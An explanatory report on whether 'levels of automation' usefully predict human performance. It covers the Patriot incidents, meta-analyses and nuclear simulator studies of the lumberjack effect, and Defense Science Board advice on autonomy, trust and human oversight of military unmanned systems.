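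SpaceNews summarised the Defense Science Board's finding as Patriot having had "too much autonomy". This fits the board's recommendation to give operators more control, but the board blamed an operating practice that didn't suit the conditions in Iraq. Hawley warns that crews who supervise too closely may be overwhelmed in a heavy missile attack.

Patriot's level of autonomy would have been a poor warning of the 2003 incidents. Level 6 described its automatic mode equally well in 1991, when it shot down no friendly aircraft, and in 2003, when it did. The level also doesn't show how well the crew are trained. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis air-defence system and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways.

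Sheridan himself drew a chart, reproduced by Hawley and colleagues in 2005, with the degree of automation on one axis and the unpredictability of the task on the other. Patriot in automatic mode would have the same degree of automation in a mass attack as in Iraq's crowded skies, but the unpredictability of the task would probably differ.

A level could still have helped by describing how the batteries were operating at that moment. If Hawley's account is right, the tactical director needed to know, before giving the order, that the batteries were at level 6 and would fire as soon as their launchers were ready.

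The Army already had more specific warnings than any level of autonomy could give, from test results on misclassified tracks, the poor performance of IFF in exercises and Hawley's 1992 paper on automation in air defence. Critics of levels want people to have better information about use and environment, but the Army had much of that information and didn't act on it.

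## Whether the degree of automation predicts performance across settings

The Patriot inquiries couldn't show how the same crews would have performed with less automation. Experimenters can test the effect of automation by giving people one task with more or less of it automated, then making the automation fail. If levels are informative, extra automation should affect a drone operator, an airline pilot and a reactor crew similarly, and designers could predict how people will perform before building a system. Researchers disagree mostly about whether results from students doing simple tasks also hold for professionals doing complicated ones.

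### Eighteen experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 experiments. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation, in tasks such as air traffic control and managing drones.

Their measure, the degree of automation, depends on how much the machine does and at which of the four stages of work, from sensing to action. One version of a system has a higher degree than another if it does more at the same stage or reaches a later stage. A hospital system that diagnoses patients and recommends treatments therefore has a higher degree than one that only diagnoses them.

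This rule can't rank every pair of systems. One product might diagnose patients fully automatically but give no advice on treatment, while another leaves diagnosis to the doctor and then lists possible treatments. Neither has the higher degree of automation, because the first automates more of the early stage and the second automates more of the later one. None of the 18 experiments made a comparison like this, but a hospital choosing between two products might have to.

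For each experiment, Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the versions by degree of automation and then by how well people did with them. They treated two versions as tied if their scores didn't differ by a statistically significant amount. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if more automation always went with a higher score, −1 if it always went with a lower one, and 0 if there was no pattern. For example, if the most automated of three versions did best and the other two tied, the correlation would be 0.82.

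| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, more automation made routine work better and easier, but people knew less about what was happening and did worse when they had to take over. Wickens called this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

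The averages combine conflicting results. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no pattern in four. The correlations also give only the direction of an effect. An experiment in which automation saved a second could get the same score as one in which it saved ten minutes, so a designer can't use the 0.51 to predict how much better a new system will be.

### From analysing to choosing

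The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps to choose an action. The degree of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. This is probably because people who have to choose an action must keep up with the situation, which prepares them to take over.

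If the landing drone's software only predicts the touchdown point and warns of crosswind, the operator has to put the facts together and decide whether to land. If the software instead proposes a landing, the operator can approve it without thinking much about the wind. If the software then fails, the operator has to work out the situation from scratch while the drone is a few metres above the ground.

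Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that designers worried about breakdowns should keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They doubted the popular advice that a medium amount of automation is best, because every increase seemed to add some risk.

The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have a result for performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. Two of those researchers, Onnasch and Manzey, also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The boundary between analysing and choosing is plausible, but two experiments from one group can't show that it matters in every kind of work.

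*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared three ways of releasing weapons: manual control, full automation and partial automation, in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. This is a reason, apart from law and ethics, to leave the decision to fire with the pilot, though faster responses on a monitoring task don't necessarily mean that pilots would recover well from a failure.

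### The 2018 exchange

In 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a critique of levels of automation by David Kaber, with responses from other researchers. Kaber had co-written four of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that he worried that individual experiments gave inconsistent results and that the models might not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He still wanted to keep levels and make them more detailed, partly because designers had nothing better.

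Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the trade-off model and argued that simplifying it in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns. Mica Endsley, who co-wrote four of the experiments, has also defended levels of automation. She argues that the trade-off is probabilistic, so it isn't refuted if it doesn't appear in a few experiments.

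Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning thought Kaber hadn't gone far enough. They mocked the idea that levels were a young theory that needed time, calling this a "65-year old infancy". They also noted that only four of the 18 experiments had used participants other than students. Of those four, one found better routine performance with more automation, one found worse, and two found no clear difference. One of those two had only three participants per level of automation, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

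Jamieson and Skraaning also described two industries that had found levels unhelpful. According to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines had told pilots to think of cockpit automation as a simple ladder of levels, but later gave this up. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, and many of the combinations have no natural order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone was finding levels useful, and nobody said yes. Silence at one workshop is slight evidence, but the lack of a natural order is a more serious problem, and it also prevents the degree of automation from ranking the two hospital products.

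Each side made concessions, some of them in later rounds of the argument:

| Researcher | Position on levels | Concession |
|---|---|---|
| Kaber | Keep them, but add detail | Results are inconsistent, and the models may not fit complex work |
| Wickens | Keep the trade-off model | Whether it applies to complex systems in real work is still open |
| Endsley | Keep them | The effect depends on displays, training and what else people have to do |
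| Jamieson and Skraaning | Consider dropping them | The predictions may be valid and useful for simple work |

Endsley's concession matters most for the wider criticism of levels. If the effect of automation depends on what else people have to do, two systems with the same degree of automation can affect their operators differently when people use them differently.

### Testing it on reactor crews

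Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the lumberjack effect in licensed nuclear operators. They used data from an experiment run for a different purpose at a research laboratory in Halden, Norway. Eight crews worked in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant with a computerised procedure system, which helps operators carry out a written procedure step by step. Each crew did the work manually and with three degrees of automation.

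The crews had to test the plant's pressure relief valves. One valve stuck open, and the crews had to notice this and close another valve to block the leak. Another problem followed, such as an electrical fault or a failed pump, and later the reactor shut down automatically. The stuck valve made both events harder to manage.

| Measure | Lumberjack prediction for more automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
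| Performance after the failure | Worse | No clear difference |
| Workload | Lower | No clear difference |
| Situation awareness | Lower | Higher |
| Operators' own ratings of how well they stayed involved | Worse | Worse |
| Routine performance | Better | Not measured |

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe three other studies in nuclear simulators. In one, from France, automated procedures made routine work more efficient, and the researchers found no disadvantage when something failed. However, the reported statistics imply only about six participants, so the study could have missed a moderate disadvantage. The slides first describe the participants as mostly engineers, but later as licensed operators.

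In a 2009 study, automation started up a whole plant while crews supported it. Process experts identified 17 occasions when a crew had probably lost track of events. The researchers studied these and concluded that the expected fall in performance had not happened. The study had no comparison group with less automation.

The remaining study suggests that the level of automation can be hard to establish. In 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer sorted six simulated scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce that classification from the simulator's records. They counted how many automatic devices were working and for how long, and sometimes subtracted the work people did by hand. Different formulas gave such different answers that almost any classification was possible. Researchers can say fairly easily how automated one procedure system is,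 but a power plant is harder to classify because it has many controllers and safety devices that switch on and off as conditions change.

### Was it a fair test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections.

**The automation didn't fail.** The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when automation breaks down, but in this experiment a valve broke while the procedure system kept working. A more capable assistant that is still working might well help a crew handle a broken valve. Endsley agrees with the other four objections but thinks the failure was realistic, because automation often gets into trouble when the underlying equipment breaks. Both points are reasonable. Plant managers can learn something useful about broken valves from the experiment, but little about how a crew would manage if the procedure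 system gave a wrong instruction.

**The awareness measure was doubtful.** After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight plant readings, and the researchers checked whether experts agreed. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that nobody has a fully validated measure for this kind of work, and that a recurring fault kept the operators thinking about the relevant readings. Their reply supports the choice of measure but doesn't show that operators knew more about the state of the plant at the time, so the surprising rise in awareness is weak evidence against the lumberjack effect.

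**The operators' opinions deserved more weight.** The operators reported more difficulty staying involved and poorer cooperation with the system when there was more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the operators may have disliked the system because it was unfamiliar. That is possible, but the operators were experienced, and they described the problem that the researchers were looking for.

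One objection is that eight crews were too few to detect an effect. Suppose seven of the eight had done worse with the most automated version than by hand. If automation made no difference, a simple test that counts only which version each crew did better with would give a 7% probability of a result at least that lopsided in either direction. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the result would not have counted as significant. Jamieson and Skraaning's own analysis answers much of this objection. Their tests used more of the data, and they still found no difference in response time or task performance after adding two more scenarios from the same series of experiments. They put the chance of detecting an effect in the larger set at 94%, although any such figure depends on the size of effect assumed.

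**Nobody measured routine performance.** The lumberjack effect is a trade-off, and the experiment looked at only one side of it.

Wickens and colleagues don't claim that the effect holds in real control rooms, and they encourage more experiments like this one. Endsley is more confident because of accidents among experienced professionals. She cites a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and judges that 58% involved people losing track of what was happening. The list shows that this problem exists outside the laboratory, but not that more automation makes the problem more common, because it leaves out flights on which automation prevented an accident or nothing went wrong.

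### Newer results

Studies from 2025 and 2026 haven't settled the argument. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, had students work alone in a nuclear simulator with two versions of an automated procedure. One version acted only with the student's consent. The other acted on its own and needed the student's approval only for critical decisions.

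Schreck and colleagues found no clear difference in overall workload, which averaged 22 out of 100 with consent and 25 with the more automated version. With the more automated version, students felt more time pressure (28 compared with 19) but responded about a fifth faster on a second task. They may have had more attention to spare but also felt that the automation was setting the pace. Under the lumberjack effect, more automation should lower workload, so this result doesn't fit it well. It also doesn't fit the idea that the effect fails only with professionals, because the students were novices.

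Earlier studies of driving also disagree about whether partial automation changes drivers' workload, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). What drivers do with their spare attention may explain some of the disagreement. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers with either kind of automation were less aware of their situation than manual drivers if they were also doing something else. Two drivers with the same car and level of automation may therefore differ greatly in awareness if one answers emails and the other watches the road.

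Researchers also have trouble applying the scales. According to Kim and colleagues, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found that Sheridan's ten-level scale can be confusing to interpret and apply, and can make it harder to review the research systematically. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Parker and colleagues, which showed that inconsistent descriptions of automation can prevent even researchers from identifying its level.

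This confusion is a smaller problem for the 2014 meta-analysis than for someone who wants to apply a result from air traffic control to a power plant. Onnasch and her colleagues only had to decide which version within each experiment was more automated, which is usually obvious. Someone applying a result across settings has to decide whether level 5 means the same thing in both places.

### One task, two settings

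The degree of automation is most useful for comparing versions of one system that the same people will use for the same job. If a designer lets the landing drone propose its own landings, the experiments give some reason to expect smoother routine landings and slower recovery when the software fails, but they don't show how large either effect would be.

Even if the lumberjack effect were equally strong everywhere, the best design would still depend on the setting. Suppose the more automated drone saves *g* seconds on each landing that goes well and costs an extra *c* seconds each time the software fails, because the operator takes longer to recover. If the software fails on a fraction *q* of landings, the extra automation saves time overall only when

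*q* < *g* ÷ (*g* + *c*)

With invented values of 10 seconds for *g* and 900 seconds for *c*, the limit is about 1.1%, or one failure in 91 landings. The table shows the result for 1,000 landings on a quiet runway, where the software rarely fails, and on a ship, where it often fails because the deck moves.

| | Runway | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Landings on which the software fails | 2 | 25 |
| Time saved on the other landings | 9,980 seconds | 9,750 seconds |
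| Extra time lost after failures | 1,800 seconds | 22,500 seconds |
| Overall | 8,180 seconds saved | 12,750 seconds lost |

The drone has the same degree of automation on the runway and on the ship, and its operators react to it in the same way. The extra automation is worth having on the runway but is a mistake on the ship, only because the software fails more often at sea. In practice, each failure would probably also have worse consequences at sea. To choose between the two versions, the navy would have to measure the failure rate and the recovery time at sea with its own operators.

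## Why the Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to abandon levels

In July 2012, the Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy and to design unmanned systems differently. The Board is a committee of outside experts that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent, nonbinding advice. It shared many complaints with the critics of driving levels, but it wanted the armed forces to hand more work to machines and thought levels were hindering this.

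### A brief to use more autonomy

The Pentagon's head of acquisition commissioned the study in March 2010. He asked a task force to look for "more aggressive application of autonomy", to identify what was limiting its use, and to anticipate weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. He also wanted a plan to realise the battlefield potential of autonomous systems as quickly as possible.

Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of Draper Laboratory led the task force. The other ten members included university researchers, retired senior officers, and people from Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems, which all sell unmanned systems. Several manufacturers also briefed the group. These companies stood to gain from a report that favoured autonomy, but the Board also went against their interests by recommending that the government own the autonomy software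 in future systems, so that any contractor could upgrade it.

The task force found that drones and ground robots were saving lives in Iraq and Afghanistan, but that the armed forces had rushed them there as prototypes. None had completed formal operational testing before troops used them. Crews often learned to operate the systems while in combat, and many didn't trust them to work as intended.

Early readers mostly noticed the report's call for more autonomy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* summarised the report without mentioning its advice to abandon levels. Goldsmith's *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems* (2012) quoted a news story that presented distrust of robots as the unexpected finding.

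### The case against levels

The Board reviewed many of the studies of levels that the Pentagon had paid for and, for several reasons, found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process".

**Levels direct attention to the computer.** A designer who has to reach the next level will ask what else the machine can do, whereas the Board wanted designers to ask what the person and the machine could achieve together. Suppose new software lets the landing drone choose when to descend to the ship, but the operator's screen doesn't show when that will be. The drone has reached a higher level, but the operator can no longer warn the deck crew. The Board thought this kind of neglect was one reason operators didn't trust their systems.

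One system can be at several levels of autonomy at once. A drone may hold its altitude automatically while one person steers its camera and another approves its route. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens partly addressed this in 2000 by grading four stages of work separately. But the Pentagon's own four-level scale gave the whole vehicle one grade, so someone had to choose which function determined it.

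The division of work between operator and vehicle changes during a mission. A drone might cross an empty sea by itself, let an operator control its camera near a harbour, and take over again if the radio fails. The Board objected that levels encouraged people to think a vehicle could stay at one level from take-off to landing.

**Levels make a poor roadmap.** If a programme office uses levels as milestones, it will pay for the functions the next level requires, even if troops need others more. The Board argued that this produces brittle designs. The armed forces then add people to handle whatever the machine can't, so a programme meant to save staff can end up needing more.

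**Roadmap writers misread Sheridan.** The Board traced most of these roadmaps to popular versions of his early work. That work described how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but people had come to treat its levels as separate stages of development, each harder to build than the one below. A higher level isn't necessarily harder to build. A drone that makes every decision over an empty test range may be much easier to build than one that offers a pilot three good routes past enemy radar.

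**Autonomy has "no value without context".** This objection is the closest to the complaint about driving levels. The Board held that how useful an autonomous capability is depends on the mission, the operating environment, the users and the vehicle. Many drones can return to base automatically if they lose radio contact. That is useful on a survey flight, but it would make a drone protecting a convoy leave just as an enemy began jamming its radio. Users also differ in their training. The Air Force took ten months to train a Predator crew member, while the Army took three months for the same position.

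The Board also thought that arguments over definitions had wasted time and money and increased fears of uncontrolled machines. It told commanders that "there are no fully autonomous systems just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers", because people supervise every system to some degree. This is reassuring about a drone whose operator can call it back, but much less so about a weapon that nobody can stop after launch, which people supervise only by setting limits beforehand.

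### Three views of one mission

The Board proposed replacing levels with a framework with three views of a design, and offered it as a starting point for the Pentagon to refine.

The echelon view covers who makes each decision, from the operator of one vehicle to a section leader to the mission commander. The timeline view covers how the work changes as a mission begins, proceeds and ends. The third view covers five trade-offs in which an improvement in one respect can cause trouble in another.

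Suppose a navy sends three drones from a ship to search a strait for boats laying mines. The table combines the first two views, and all the details are invented.

| | Start of the mission | Search | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator of one drone** | The drone takes off by itself, and the operator can abort | The drone follows its route and marks boats, and the operator identifies them | The drone times its descent, and the operator checks that the deck is clear |
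| **Section leader** | Software divides the strait between the drones, and the leader approves | Software proposes new areas if a drone fails, and the leader chooses | The leader sets the landing order |
| **Mission commander** | Sets the aim and the limits, such as staying out of a neighbour's airspace | Decides whether a suspicious boat justifies changing the plan | Decides whether to search again |

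No single level could describe all nine boxes. The table also shows that autonomy needn't be in the vehicle. Software that divides the strait sensibly could be more useful than software that flies each drone a little better. The Board thought the Pentagon had concentrated too much on flying and navigation and neglected tools for planning and for interpreting the data.

Four hours into the search, fog comes in. In clear air each drone could watch 20 km of the 60 km strait, so the three covered all of it. In fog each can watch only 8 km, so together they cover 24 km, or 40% of the strait. The operators now have to identify boats from blurred images. The section leader has to bring the drones closer together or leave gaps between them. The commander must decide whether to watch the main shipping lane continuously or search the whole strait less often. A designer who had anticipated this might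 have the system warn the commander as coverage fell, instead of leaving three operators to discover the problem separately.

The five trade-offs are easier to follow when applied to the same mission. One list in the Board's report swaps the descriptions of "impact" and "perspectives", so the table follows the report's fuller explanation, which matches the co-chairs' slides, Murphy and Shields (2012), *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*.

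| Trade-off | What designers have to balance | What could go wrong in the strait |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best results in expected conditions, and the ability to cope with surprises | Software that recognises boats very well in clear air fails in fog |
| Plans | Following a plan efficiently, and checking that it still makes sense | A drone completes its search pattern after the boats have moved elsewhere |
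| Impact | Central control, and decisions spread among several units | Three drones wait for one busy leader to assign them new areas |
| Perspectives | A close local view, and the wider picture | An operator zooms in on one boat and misses two others |
| Responsibility | Short-term goals, and long-term ones | A drone films for so long that it has no fuel left to wait for a steady deck |

The Board listed warning signs for every trade-off except the one about perspectives. If the navy often has unexpected breakdowns, or needs more staff than the maker promised, the design may be fitted too closely to expected conditions. If operators keep improvising new plans that miss important constraints, the software may be following plans efficiently without checking them.

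### What the Predator cost in people

The Board illustrated its trade-offs with the Predator, a large American drone that crews flew by remote control. A patrol, or "orbit", keeps a drone over an area around the clock. Military planners had expected to fly 20 patrols, but demand rose to 85, and the Board reported that it wasn't uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol. At that rate, the increase would raise the number of people needed from 3,400 to 14,450. The Air Force said its most critical personnel problem was staffing its unmanned aircraft.

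The Board gave three more figures:

- The extra data that the Predator collected required 30% more analysts.
- Only 5% of its data reached soldiers on foot.
- Moving take-off and landing from people to the aircraft could cut operating costs by 30%.

These figures are historical, and the Board cited no sources alongside them. The saving on take-off and landing was a projection. The wording leaves it unclear whether total costs would fall by 30% or whether 30% of the costs could be reduced to some extent.

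The data outside the 5% wasn't necessarily useless to soldiers. Most hours of video over a road show an empty road, and a patrol on foot wants the two minutes that show someone burying a bomb. More worryingly, those two minutes may have been in the other 95%, though we can't tell from the figure how often that happened.

The numbers of analysts are also hard to reconcile. The Board said about a third of the staff supporting Air Force drones processed and interpreted data, which would be about 57 people on a patrol with 170. The Federation of American Scientists quoted another passage in the report that gives 19 analysts per patrol. The figures may cover different shifts or units. In the same passage, the Board forecast that new wide-area sensors could require up to 2,000 analysts per patrol, or 170,000 for 85 patrols. Even if the forecast was far too high, it supports the Board's point that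 flying the drone was only part of the problem, because a Predator that flew itself perfectly would still have produced more video than people could watch.

### How strong the case is

The Board's objections to a single grade for a whole vehicle are convincing even without much evidence. Anyone who lists what a drone's crew does during one flight will find that the crew and the drone divide the work in several ways. The claim that levels lead to brittle designs and extra staffing is causal, so it needs more support than the Board provided.

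The Board drew on briefings, site visits, published research and its members' experience. Such evidence can reveal a problem but can't easily show how much of it levels caused. A good test, which the Board did not run, would compare similar programmes, some with levels as milestones and others with targets such as "find a boat in fog with two operators". It would measure the number of staff, the number of breakdowns and the cost of adapting each system to a new job.

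The Predator is a weak example for this purpose because the Board itself gave other reasons for the aircraft's staffing problem. The early systems were remotely piloted demonstrators whose designers had given little thought to which tasks a computer could take over. The armed forces rushed them to war, and troops then used them for jobs nobody had planned. Much of the trouble therefore came from too little automation and preparation. A programme office with a roadmap based on levels might even have asked sooner for automatic landing, one of the improvements the Board wanted.

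The advice to abandon levels also goes further than some of the arguments for it justify. If Sheridan's levels sensibly describe one moment of interaction, designers could still use them for that. In the table for the strait, for example, level 5 would fairly describe the section leader approving the software's plan. The Board had good reasons to drop levels as roadmaps and as labels for whole vehicles, but weaker reasons to drop them as descriptions of single functions.

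The board's own framework raises sensible questions but has no method for scoring the answers, whereas the NIST scores were precise but hard to justify. Suppose one company offers the navy a drone that copes better with fog, and another offers one that needs two fewer operators. The framework would help the navy notice the trade-off, but not choose between the drones.

The Board acknowledged that designers would still need a formal measure of brittleness. Murphy and Shields called for new ways to quantify trade-offs, coordination overhead, and resilience. Without such measures, a contractor could complete all three views and still deliver a brittle drone.

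### A procedure for dividing the work

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) offer a more definite procedure, called interdependence analysis, in *Coactive Design*. They had already made interdependence the centre of their approach to robot design in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), before the Board reported. IHMC (2017), the Florida research institute where several of them worked, defines interdependence as the complementary relationships that people or machines rely on to manage "required or opportunistic dependencies in joint activity". A dependency is required if the job can't be done without help, and opportunistic if help is optional but would improve the result.

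The analysis works roughly as follows:

1. Break the job into tasks and list the abilities each one needs.
2. For each ability, judge whether the person or machine that might perform the task can do it alone, can do it but not always reliably, can contribute but needs help, or can't do it.
3. Judge whether the others could make the work more efficient or more reliable, whether their help is essential, or whether they can't help at all.
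4. Use these answers to decide what each side must be able to observe, predict and direct.

The last step turns a general wish for teamwork into requirements engineers can design for and test against. In this invented example, the drone lands on a ship and the operator supports it.

| Ability needed | Drone | Operator's help | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track the moving deck | Usually reliable, but spray can block its camera | Improves reliability | A display of the estimated deck position and a way to correct it |
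| Check that the deck is clear | Needs help, because it can miss a crouching sailor | Essential | Clear video early enough to act on, and a command to break off |
| Choose when to descend | Can do it alone | None, because a person is too slow | A countdown, so the crew know when to keep clear |
| Make the last corrections | Can do it alone | None | A known rule for when the drone will climb away |

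The analysis shows the need to provide a countdown and to send the video earlier. The ten-level scale includes a supervisor with a veto, but it doesn't identify either need.

The table changes with the setting. A fenced runway doesn't move and nobody should be on it, so the operator's check might be useful but not essential. If the navy then wanted one operator to look after four drones, it could see from the two tables that this might work on runways, but that four ship landings close together could leave some decks unchecked.

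A designer can add numbers to the analysis where they exist. Suppose the drone locates the deck correctly on 980 of 1,000 approaches, and an operator with a good display catches 18 of the 20 mistakes in time. The number of bad approaches that continue falls from 20 to 2. If the operator also breaks off 3% of the good approaches by mistake, that adds about 29 unnecessary attempts. Whether catching the 18 mistakes justifies those attempts depends on the fuel left and on what a bad landing would do to the ship. These figures have to be measured, because the analysis only identifies the relationship between them.

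Interdependence analysis fills only part of the gap in the Board's framework. Two experts might disagree on whether a person's help is essential or merely useful, and the team has to repeat the analysis for each important environment. The analysis also doesn't produce a total for ranking two drones. But it can show that one of them lacks a way for the operator to correct the drone's estimate of the deck's position, which may be more useful to a buyer than knowing that both are at level 6.

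### Self-sufficient and self-directed

The Board's report prompted *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), which extends the report's argument and distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. A machine is self-sufficient if it can look after itself, and self-directed if it is free from outside control. A drone that can land safely in any weather but has to wait for permission to do so is highly self-sufficient and not very self-directed.

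The distinction helps explain two opposite mistakes, which Bradshaw and his co-authors call under-reliance and over-trust. In their example of under-reliance, NASA didn't let its early Mars rovers use all their abilities, and had a large team of engineers manage them closely, because losing one would have been so expensive. Over-trust is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A single ranking can't show either mistake, because both depend on the gap between what the machine can do and what people allow it to do.

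That gap also depends on the setting. Their example is a thermostat, which controls the temperature of a house very well without help but isn't designed to work outdoors in Antarctica. It is equally free from human control in both places, but it is self-sufficient only in the house.

Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels treat different kinds of work as interchangeable, encourage people to see simultaneous activities as a sequence, and give software engineers too little guidance. These arguments are useful, but they don't independently confirm the Board's view, because David Woods, one of the four authors, was a member of its task force. His involvement makes the article a better source on what happened inside the group. It says the group unanimously found the definitions of levels irrelevant to the real problems.

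Shneiderman reached a similar conclusion in 2020 with a chart that plots human control against automation. A system's place on the chart depends partly on its conditions of use. He thinks designers should aim for high automation and high human control when a task is poorly understood and its conditions vary. When conditions are standardised, as in a lift shaft, the computer can safely take more control.

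This makes the choice of design depend partly on the environment again, but the chart can't show change over time. The landing drone, for example, would start its approach with high automation and high human control, then lose most of the human control in the last few metres.

Shneiderman rejects the idea that computers can be teammates, which he attributes to Johnson and his co-authors. He wants designers to treat computers as tools that support people. The dispute makes little difference to the landing table, because a good tool and a good teammate would both need a clear display and a command to break off. It matters more after an accident, when calling the machine a teammate could suggest that it shares the blame. Bradshaw, who worked with Johnson, avoids that conclusion by holding that only people can be responsible for the consequences.

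### What the Pentagon adopted

By 2015, the Pentagon had adopted much of the Board's language. In *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, Bornstein (2015) presented the work of a group that coordinated autonomy research across the department and had a budget of $149 million that year. He repeated the Board's three views, its advice to separate software from vehicles, and its call for new ways to test autonomous systems. Testing was one of the group's four main areas of research. The slides also listed unpredictable environments among the hardest problems, since engineers can't test every condition a machine might encounter.

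Bornstein didn't repeat the advice to abandon levels. On one slide, Bornstein called for a design that allowed "different levels of authority, control, and collaboration". On another, Bornstein proposed that people and machines adjust the level of authority to suit the mission and how well each was performing. These levels can change from minute to minute, so the Board's objection to fixing one level for a whole mission doesn't apply to them. This is close to the descriptive use the Board thought Sheridan had intended.

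The group was also studying a different approach, in which the Pentagon would license a machine for particular tasks, somewhat as it qualifies human operators. A licence could cover landing on a runway by day but not on a ship at night, so it would account for both use and environment. But according to Bornstein's slides, no further studies were planned once that study was complete.

These slides are good evidence that the Board influenced how research managers described their work. They can't show whether programme offices changed their designs or needed fewer people as a result. The slides list manpower savings among the reasons for pursuing autonomy, so staffing was still a concern three years after the Board's report.

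The Pentagon's weapons directive of November 2012, issued four months after the Board's report, sorted weapons by who selects the target and included exemptions that depend on use. This fits the Board's emphasis on context, but the timing alone doesn't show that the Board influenced the directive. The department's 2018 roadmap had no numbered levels but still described a path of rising autonomy, which gave the impression of successive steps.

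Levels remained in use outside the Pentagon. Shneiderman complained in 2020 that one-dimensional scales were still widely influential, and engineers were proposing new ones for flying robots in 2024. The Board's advice posed a practical problem for these engineers, because a customer can quickly compare drones by number, while the Board's framework requires the engineers to find out how the drone will be used. When the Board studied autonomy again in 2016, its main concern had become trust.

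## What other defence advisory reports concluded about oversight

In November 2014, the Pentagon's head of acquisition asked the Defense Science Board to study autonomy again and identify the scientific, engineering and policy problems limiting its use. The board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) defined autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an entity that may act within specific boundaries, and it didn't bring back levels. Under this definition, autonomy depends on which decision people hand over and where the boundaries lie.

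The study also explained why a machine's success in a warehouse or mine is weak evidence that it will succeed in war. A company can often rearrange the workplace to suit the machine and leave the hard parts of a job to people, and it rarely faces an opponent trying to defeat the machine. Armed forces usually have to take the environment as they find it, may be unable to send people where the machine fails, and must expect deception.

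### Six barriers to trust

The Defense Science Board wanted people's trust in a system to match what the system can do. Its study lists six barriers to this, which can lead to the over-trust or under-reliance that Bradshaw and his co-authors described. The examples in the table are invented and use the drone that lands on a ship.

| Barrier | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The machine senses and reasons differently from people | The drone tracks the deck by radar, but the operator sees only fog and thinks it is lost |
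| It doesn't recognise changes in itself or its surroundings | Ice builds up on the wings and the drone flies as if they were clean |
| People can't observe, predict, direct or later check its actions | The drone breaks off without warning and keeps no record of why |
| People and machine don't share a goal | The operator wants it down before the fuel runs out, while the software waits for a steadier deck |
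| The interface is poor | The command to break off is three menus deep |
| The machine learns | After a month at sea it approaches faster than the operator expects |

The drone could be at level 6 in every row. The study's example of conflicting goals comes from airline accidents in the 1990s, in which a crew might be trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was commanding a climb for another landing attempt.

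For machines that learn, the study suggested giving operators a record of each machine's training, much like a soldier's service history, and having people and machines rehearse missions together. Some of this overlaps with interdependence analysis, which Bradshaw, a member of the study group, helped to develop.

### When a machine reaches its limits

The study distinguished a human in the loop from a human on the loop partly by what each does when a system reaches its limits. A person in the loop confirms normal actions and refuses any that fall outside the design constraints or the operational context. A person on the loop lets normal actions go ahead and may also allow actions outside those limits in order to take advantage of an opportunity.

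Suppose the navy has tested the landing drone in winds of up to 25 knots, the wind has reached 30, and the drone is carrying film of a boat laying mines. Under this scheme, an operator in the loop would refuse the landing, while one on the loop could allow it. That freedom may be valuable in a war, but the operator would be using it in conditions the navy hasn't tested. The scheme also combines whether the operator is in or on the loop with whether the operator may approve exceptions, which are separate choices. A commander could let an operator in the loop approve exceptions, or forbid one on the loop from doing so.

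The Defense Science Board said that only humans could change a mission's parameters or the rules of engagement, and that most autonomous combat systems would act under a field commander's direct oversight. Otherwise, human involvement depended on the task. In cyber defence, an existing system was inspecting more than 3 million packets of data a second on one Pentagon network. If one packet in a million looked suspicious, an operator would have less than a third of a second to approve each response. The board wanted software to respond by itself when an option fit the legal and policy rules. If every option broke at least one rule, the software would have to find a workaround or request a waiver.

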